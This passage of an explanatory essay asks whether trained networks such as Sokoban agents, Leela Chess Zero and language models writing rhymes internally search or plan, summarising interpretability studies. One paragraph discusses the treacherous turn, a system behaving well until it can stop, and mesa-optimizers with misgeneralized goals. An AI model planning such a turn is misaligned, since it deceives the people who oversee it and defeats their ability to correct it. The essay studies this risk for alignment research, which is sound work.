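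Capable systems may not need to do this. The missile in *Selection vs Control* can keep a simple model of where its target is and work out its course from a formula. It then has a goal and a model, but it falls outside the 2019 definition because it doesn't search. Demski thought that systems start to resemble agents before they reach the point of searching. Vendrov gives the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft. It plays extremely well, but Vendrov thinks it very likely doesn't compare many possibilities before it acts.

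Searching in a model also brings its own errors. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* compares two ways of finding a particular rock in a pile by its mass. One is to compare the rocks directly on a balance, and the other is to weigh each rock, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. The second method fails if the scale drifts during the weighing, if the spreadsheet loses data, or if nobody can tell afterwards which rock an entry refers to. The first method depends only on the balance. Many controllers have a similar advantage. They respond to what happens in the system, so they can work well even when the designer's model of it is slightly wrong.

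The case for a model is strongest where mistakes do serious harm. A controller that learns only from what happens can discover that a mistake is fatal only by making it, while a system with a good enough model can reject the plan beforehand. Demski judged that powerful controllers work best with a search inside them, but that judgment was about the methods known in 2019 and does not show that training a network would lead to the same design.

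The two kinds of process also occur inside each other. Choosing which candidate to evaluate next is a control problem, because a search can't recover the computing time it has used. Some algorithms also build a model of which candidates are likely to score well and use it to decide what to try. Good control may therefore account for much of an efficient search's success.

For safety, the assumption matters most to the *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well until it is in a position to stop. Planning one requires predicting how people would respond to bad behaviour now and later. Demski suggested, without much confidence because nobody understood these systems well, that a controller without search might be severely misaligned but would not carry out an explicitly planned treacherous turn. If that is right, the 2019 definition covers the systems most capable of planned deception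 but excludes others that could do harm with less planning.

### Search and coherent goals

People set the goals of Newell and Simon's programs. Simon and Newell warned in 1971 that the word "search" might make readers imagine a little person inside the head doing the searching. The idea that search explains why a system has a lasting goal of its own comes from the later discussion.

Hubinger and colleagues define optimizers by search because a system that chooses each output by its score on one objective will tend to produce outputs that work toward the same end. This should continue in situations unlike those in training, because the system uses the objective to decide what to do each time. A set of habits has no common source, so in an unfamiliar situation the habits might work toward different ends. The paper leaves open, however, whether search is necessary or sufficient for this consistency.

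A system does not seem to need an explicit representation of its objective to steer towards a result, as Flint's example of the regrowing tree suggests. *Selection vs Control* also describes thermostat-like systems with many sensors and many ways of responding, in which no single part represents the target. Such a system could steer quite reliably towards one result, even though someone who looked inside it for an objective would not find one.

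Whether search is sufficient depends on where the goal comes from. johnswentworth's essay opens with the example of a man called Benito, whose jobs over a couple of years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting moderation policies for a website and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Benito could plan for all of these, so someone who studied only his ability to plan would learn very little about what he wanted.

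This creates a tension between two of the assumptions. The wider the range of goals a search can accept, the less we can infer from its presence about which goal the system will pursue. A network that always passes the same goal to its search could be as single-minded as the 2019 paper warns. Another network might take a new goal from each request. Even if carrying out requests counts as that network's single objective, the objective would lie in the part that interprets requests, not in the search.

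A coherent goal may also be hard to recognize from behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to reduce the amount of stuff in existence. The robot cleans very well because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. If it learned the truth, it would stop cleaning, even though its objective and its way of searching would not have changed.

Finding a search process inside the maze agent from the first section would likewise not show whether the agent was heading for doors or for red things. Researchers would also have to find what sets the search's goal and check whether that goal stays the same when the doors are blue.

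## Trained networks compared with the classical algorithms

The most detailed account so far of planning inside a trained network comes from studies of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes across a small grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Two papers from 2025 analyse Sokoban-playing networks of a type called DRC, which Arthur Guez and others introduced in 2019. A DRC network stores several sets of numbers for each square of the board and updates them a few times before every move.

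These networks are *model-free*, meaning they learn from reward alone, with no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. Yet they solve more levels when they get extra time before moving. Planning would explain this, but a large collection of learned habits might too.

### Reading a plan from the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The 2019 definition of an optimizer differs because it requires an explicit objective but no predictions.

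Bush and colleagues used probes to look for plans. A *probe* is a small classifier trained separately to predict a particular fact from a network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it runs. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for both. The agent's later moves showed which answers were right.

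The probes did far better than similar probes given the raw board, so they were not simply computing the answers from the board. Across a whole board, their answers usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap. Several paths grew at once over successive updates, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra updates, the paths became better predictions of its later moves.

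In some levels, the network's early path turned out to be blocked, and the network replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans. Their evidence for this condition consists of examples, whereas they directly measured how plans influence behaviour.

To measure this, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They then altered the activations so that the probes read the squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as pointing the right way. When they altered the activations for the agent's own route, the agent took the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on the layer. Altering those for a box's route succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of levels, and random alterations of similar size succeeded in at most 34 per cent. The paths that the probes read therefore help determine the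 agent's moves.

### How a path grows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* goes further and uses the network's weights to explain how the paths arise. The network it studies has 96 *channels*, each storing one number for every square. The researchers inspected them all and classed 59 as *path channels*, which hold planned movements. For example, one may be active wherever a box will move down, and another wherever a box will move right.

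Suppose a box must move down two squares and then right two squares to reach its target. The finished plan would look like this.

| Square | Active channel |
|---|---|
| row 1, column 1 (the box) | down |
| row 2, column 1 | down |
| row 3, column 1 | right |
| row 3, column 2 | right |
| row 3, column 3 (the target) | none |

The network builds this path with *kernels*, small sets of weights that it applies at every square. It starts by activating squares next to the box and the target. A forward kernel then extends "down" in row 1 to row 2, and a backward kernel extends "right" in column 2 of the bottom row back to column 1. Other kernels add turns, for example by putting "right" in the square below a "down". The kernels for going straight have larger weights, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

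These kernels encode where a push moves a box, so they are part of a model of the game. Walls produce negative values that stop a path from growing into them. Because the kernels work in both directions, a negative value at the end of a path can also travel back along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can grow. This probably explains the replaced paths that Bush and colleagues saw.

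The box in the example could equally well go right first and then down. In such a level, both paths begin to form with similar strength. At the box's square, the channels for different directions suppress one another, so the slightly stronger direction soon suppresses the weaker one. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both paths stayed active.

They also tested the account by wiping what channels had stored from the previous step. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Wiping 37 random path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but multiplying the weights of the extension kernels by 1.4 let it keep longer paths stable and solve a 40 by 40 level. This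 is unusually good evidence, because the researchers used their explanation to make the network do something new. They also found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks they had trained separately.

### Whether the Sokoban network has a separate test

An activation in a path channel represents a step of a path, and its strength helps determine whether that path survives. For this reason, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* compares the activations to a value function, an estimate of how good each action would be. Positive values spread from targets and negative ones from obstacles.

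However, the description includes no step that scores a finished path. Targets and walls shape each path as it grows, much as they would in a program in which the test had been moved into the generator. Some comparison remains at the box's square, where the directions compete, but the activations being compared come from the generator itself.

The network prefers short paths. The agent loses 0.1 points of reward for each move during training, which favors shorter solutions, but the network's activations don't include this penalty as a score. Short paths usually win because the network extends each path from both ends, and the ends of a short path meet sooner. If each end grew by one square per update, a six-square route would join up after three updates and a ten-square route after five, by which time the shorter route might have suppressed the longer one. The researchers used this effect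 to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

Both papers liken the process to *bidirectional search*, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. In a tree with ten branches at each node, a search six steps deep has a million leaves, but two searches of three steps have only 2,000 in total. The network tends to choose whichever path connects first. This resembles A* with h set to zero, which reaches the nearest places first, except that the network doesn't record each path's cost.

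*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer, citing its planning process and learned values. The network forms alternative paths and chooses between them, which is a large part of what the 2019 definition requires. It is more doubtful that the network explicitly represents an objective. It represents where the targets are, so it can handle a new board, as A* can handle a new destination. But the aim of getting boxes onto targets is spread across the kernels that start paths, stop them and let them compete. Nobody has found a part that could be replaced to give the same network a different aim, such as pushing boxes into corners.

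### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

A year earlier, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) had reported signs of something similar in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that follows AlphaZero's design. Even without tree search, Leela's policy network plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. The paper investigated whether this network uses *look-ahead* within a single forward pass, meaning that it represents future moves along the best line of play and uses them to choose the present move.

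The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not, each with a single winning move. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers could test this by *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the activations for one square and one layer from the altered run into the original one. A large change in the output means that the output depended on the overwritten information. Patching the square of the follow-up move, such as h4, had an average effect large enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 per cent to about 13 per cent. The most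 influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect that would reduce it only to about 37 per cent.

Transformers move information between positions through components called *attention heads*. One head often carried information from the square of the follow-up move back to the square of the first move. The head has 4,096 connections between pairs of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting only the connection between those two squares was enough to lower a move's probability from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. A probe also identified the follow-up move in 92 per cent of puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained copy of the network.

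This was strong evidence of look-ahead in a network trained to play well, not to demonstrate a mechanism. Jenner and colleagues did not call it search, because they had not tested whether the network compares several lines. A network could pass all these tests while examining only one candidate move. For example, it could select a move because the position resembles familiar ones, compute what would follow, and play that move if the result is good or a safe one if it isn't. Showing a comparison requires finding positions where information about one line affects the choice of another.

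Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested 609 puzzles that had two good lines, between which the network divided its probability about equally. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. Part of this effect is automatic, because probabilities add up to one, so lowering the probability of one move raises the total for the rest. But the follow-up moves of both lines affected the choice, so the network had computed something about each of them. This is the best evidence so far that it compares alternatives, although it covers only positions with two attractive moves. Cruz cautions that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

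Some of the other results fit classical search less well. Cruz found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, but the mechanism depended on the type of position. One attention head mattered most in lines that ended in checkmate, and another in longer lines that did not. A minimax program applies the same procedure in every position. Minimax also depends on finding the opponent's best reply, but patching the squares of the opponent's moves had little direct effect unless one of the player's own moves used the same square. Probes recovered some information about those replies, and in many puzzles the reply is obvious, so the network may handle replies in a way that patching does not reveal.

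### Solutions that Leela finds and drops

A program that searches normally plays the best move it has found, but Leela's policy network does not always do so. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the *logit lens*, which passes the activations from a middle layer straight to the network's output to show what move it would choose if it stopped there. They found 8,648 puzzles in which some middle layer preferred the right move but the final output did not. The right move led to checkmate in almost half of them. The same selection criteria gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

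The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern as before, and a probe could decode the follow-up move in up to 79 per cent of them, compared with 90 per cent of solved ones. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe play, so a quiet move often replaced a sacrifice or a check. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

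Trying both moves and comparing the network's own values for the resulting positions would have caught most of these mistakes. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network gave a higher value to the position after the right move than to the position after the move it chose. The weights thus contain a good enough evaluation, and the full program uses it in its tree search, but the policy doesn't seem to make this comparison in a single pass. Training didn't favour this caution either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it gave the right move an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits.

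Reading the output layer by layer can also give a false impression of search. In one puzzle, the network ranked captures highest at first, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and finally the winning knight sacrifice. This resembles a player trying one candidate after another, but the ranking may have changed only because later layers had more information, without any test rejecting the earlier moves.

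### Planned words in language models

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme in advance, even though it writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Its activations already represented "rabbit" before it began that line. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead, so the words before the rhyme changed as well as the rhyme.

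*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides this behaviour into two stages. *Forward planning* creates a representation of a later word, and *backward planning* uses that representation to choose the words that come before. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the same division but requires that the representation cause the model both to produce the later word and to write a context that suits it.

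One of their examples is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun, so representing "accountant" early can help it choose "an". After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so there is no backward planning.

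Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 family of models. The smallest always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" when it was needed. Removing that model's representations of the planned noun made it worse at this. Strengthening these representations where models had failed produced many more correct answers, even in some of the smaller models.

Rhyming couplets gave a different result. Changing the rhyme representations at the end of the first line made the larger models end the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the earlier words in the second line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so the target rhyme mostly did not shape them.

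Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models. They removed the last word from second lines the models had written, then asked each model to complete the line without seeing the first one. All the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words did point towards it. The two results are compatible if the preparation is real but weak, since beating chance is easier than making one line suit a rhyme better than another. Hanna and Ameisen's method also missed a fair number of rhyme representations.

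### Information that a model has but does not use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They distinguish information that a probe can read at some point in the text from information there that the model uses. At the line break in a couplet, a probe could read the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family. They then replaced the activations at that point with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match, in up to 63 per cent of attempts. The replacement had almost no effect in the other models.

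Changing the activations at the last word of the first line did affect the rhyme in most of the other models. For example, replacing the activations for "fright" with those for "fear" produced a second line that ended in "appear". These models probably use that word directly when they produce the rhyme, so they don't need a plan at the line break. This also weakens part of the evidence from Maar and colleagues, who often made their changes at the same word. Such a change could alter the sound that the model has to match without changing any plan.

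Even the clearest of these cases differs considerably from search. When "rabbit" was suppressed, Claude used "habit" instead, so more than one ending was available to it. That does not show that the model scored the two words in advance by the lines they would allow. The process looks more like means-ends analysis, but only where the model plans backward from a chosen word to the words before it.

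Language models can also work out short paths without writing anything down. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu (2026) trained and prompted models to find paths through graphs in a single forward pass, with no help on the intermediate steps. Very small transformers learned to plan three steps ahead, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned five, and GPT-5.4 managed seven from a few examples in its prompt. A model that had learned to plan five steps could sometimes plan eight, so discovering a strategy was harder than applying it. The experiments don't show which algorithm the models use, but one would expect such a limit if each step takes up some of the network's layers.

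For longer problems, models write out their reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes probes that can sometimes detect the final answer early in this text. The paper interprets the signal as a vague impression of the answer, not the end of a path the model has already planned. This interpretation fits the suggestion that part of a language model's search happens in the text it writes.

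### The five questions

The questions about the bicycle lock now have only partial answers.

| | Sokoban network | Leela's policy network | Language model writing a rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | a path, often incomplete | a move, with some of what follows it | a word to end the line |
| Generator | kernels that extend paths from both ends | unknown | unknown |
| Evaluation | values from targets and walls, then competition between directions | mostly unknown; late layers favour safety | unknown |
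| Memory | path channels, which last from move to move | activations for each square during one pass | activations at earlier words |
| End and result | a fixed number of updates; the next move | the last layer; a probability for each move | the last layer; the next token |
| Closest classical method | bidirectional search | none established | means-ends analysis, in some cases |

In all three columns, candidates influence an earlier choice. Researchers know how the candidates are produced only for Sokoban, which is also the only case where they have observed one alternative suppressing another. In Leela, the experiments with two good lines make it likely that the network compares them, but nobody knows what computes the strength of each line. No study has found a component that receives a candidate from elsewhere in the network and returns a score for it. Newell and Simon's phrase about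 progressively modifying structures describes the Sokoban network better than their division of a problem into a generator and a test.

The last row also depends on how much detail is available. The Sokoban plans first looked like bidirectional search in pictures, and the comparison became convincing once analysis of the weights showed how paths grew from both ends. A similar analysis of Leela might make its algorithm look more or less classical.

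### What probes and interventions can miss

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Bush and colleagues guessed correctly that a Sokoban network would plan square by square. If they had guessed wrong, their probes could have missed the planning, as in the earlier case of threats and pins in chess. Probes can also suggest planning where there is none. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's later outputs, but nobody would say that the model plans them.

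Interventions are better evidence of use, but changing one component at a time can miss a mechanism that several components share. When Ma and Rui replaced the output of single attention heads at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, they found no measurable effect. Replacing five heads together changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of attempts. If they had tested only single heads, they might have concluded that attention played no part.

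A successful intervention can also mislead, because it puts the network into a state that it might never reach by itself. A representation that has an effect when inserted may normally have none, and Ma and Rui leave this possibility open for their own result. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related problem in tests of *circuits*, the sets of components that are supposed to account for a behaviour. Such tests usually replace the signals from the rest of the network, which changes the conditions in which the circuit runs. In 13 to 24 per cent of comparisons on four language tasks, a standard measure gave the better score to the circuit that reproduced the behaviour less well.

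Whether an experiment can detect a separate test depends on its examples as much as its method. Jenner and colleagues used puzzles that the network solved and that had one clear answer, because they needed to know which future moves to look for. A separate test would be hard to detect in such puzzles because it would have little to reject. An experiment could include puzzles where the first proposals are bad, and it could also change what counts as good without changing the proposals. Sandmann and colleagues came closest to the second when they reduced the weight on the opponent's threats. The network then chose different moves, but they could not say precisely how it implements its preference for safety, so it remains unclear whether they had changed a test or only a learned tendency.
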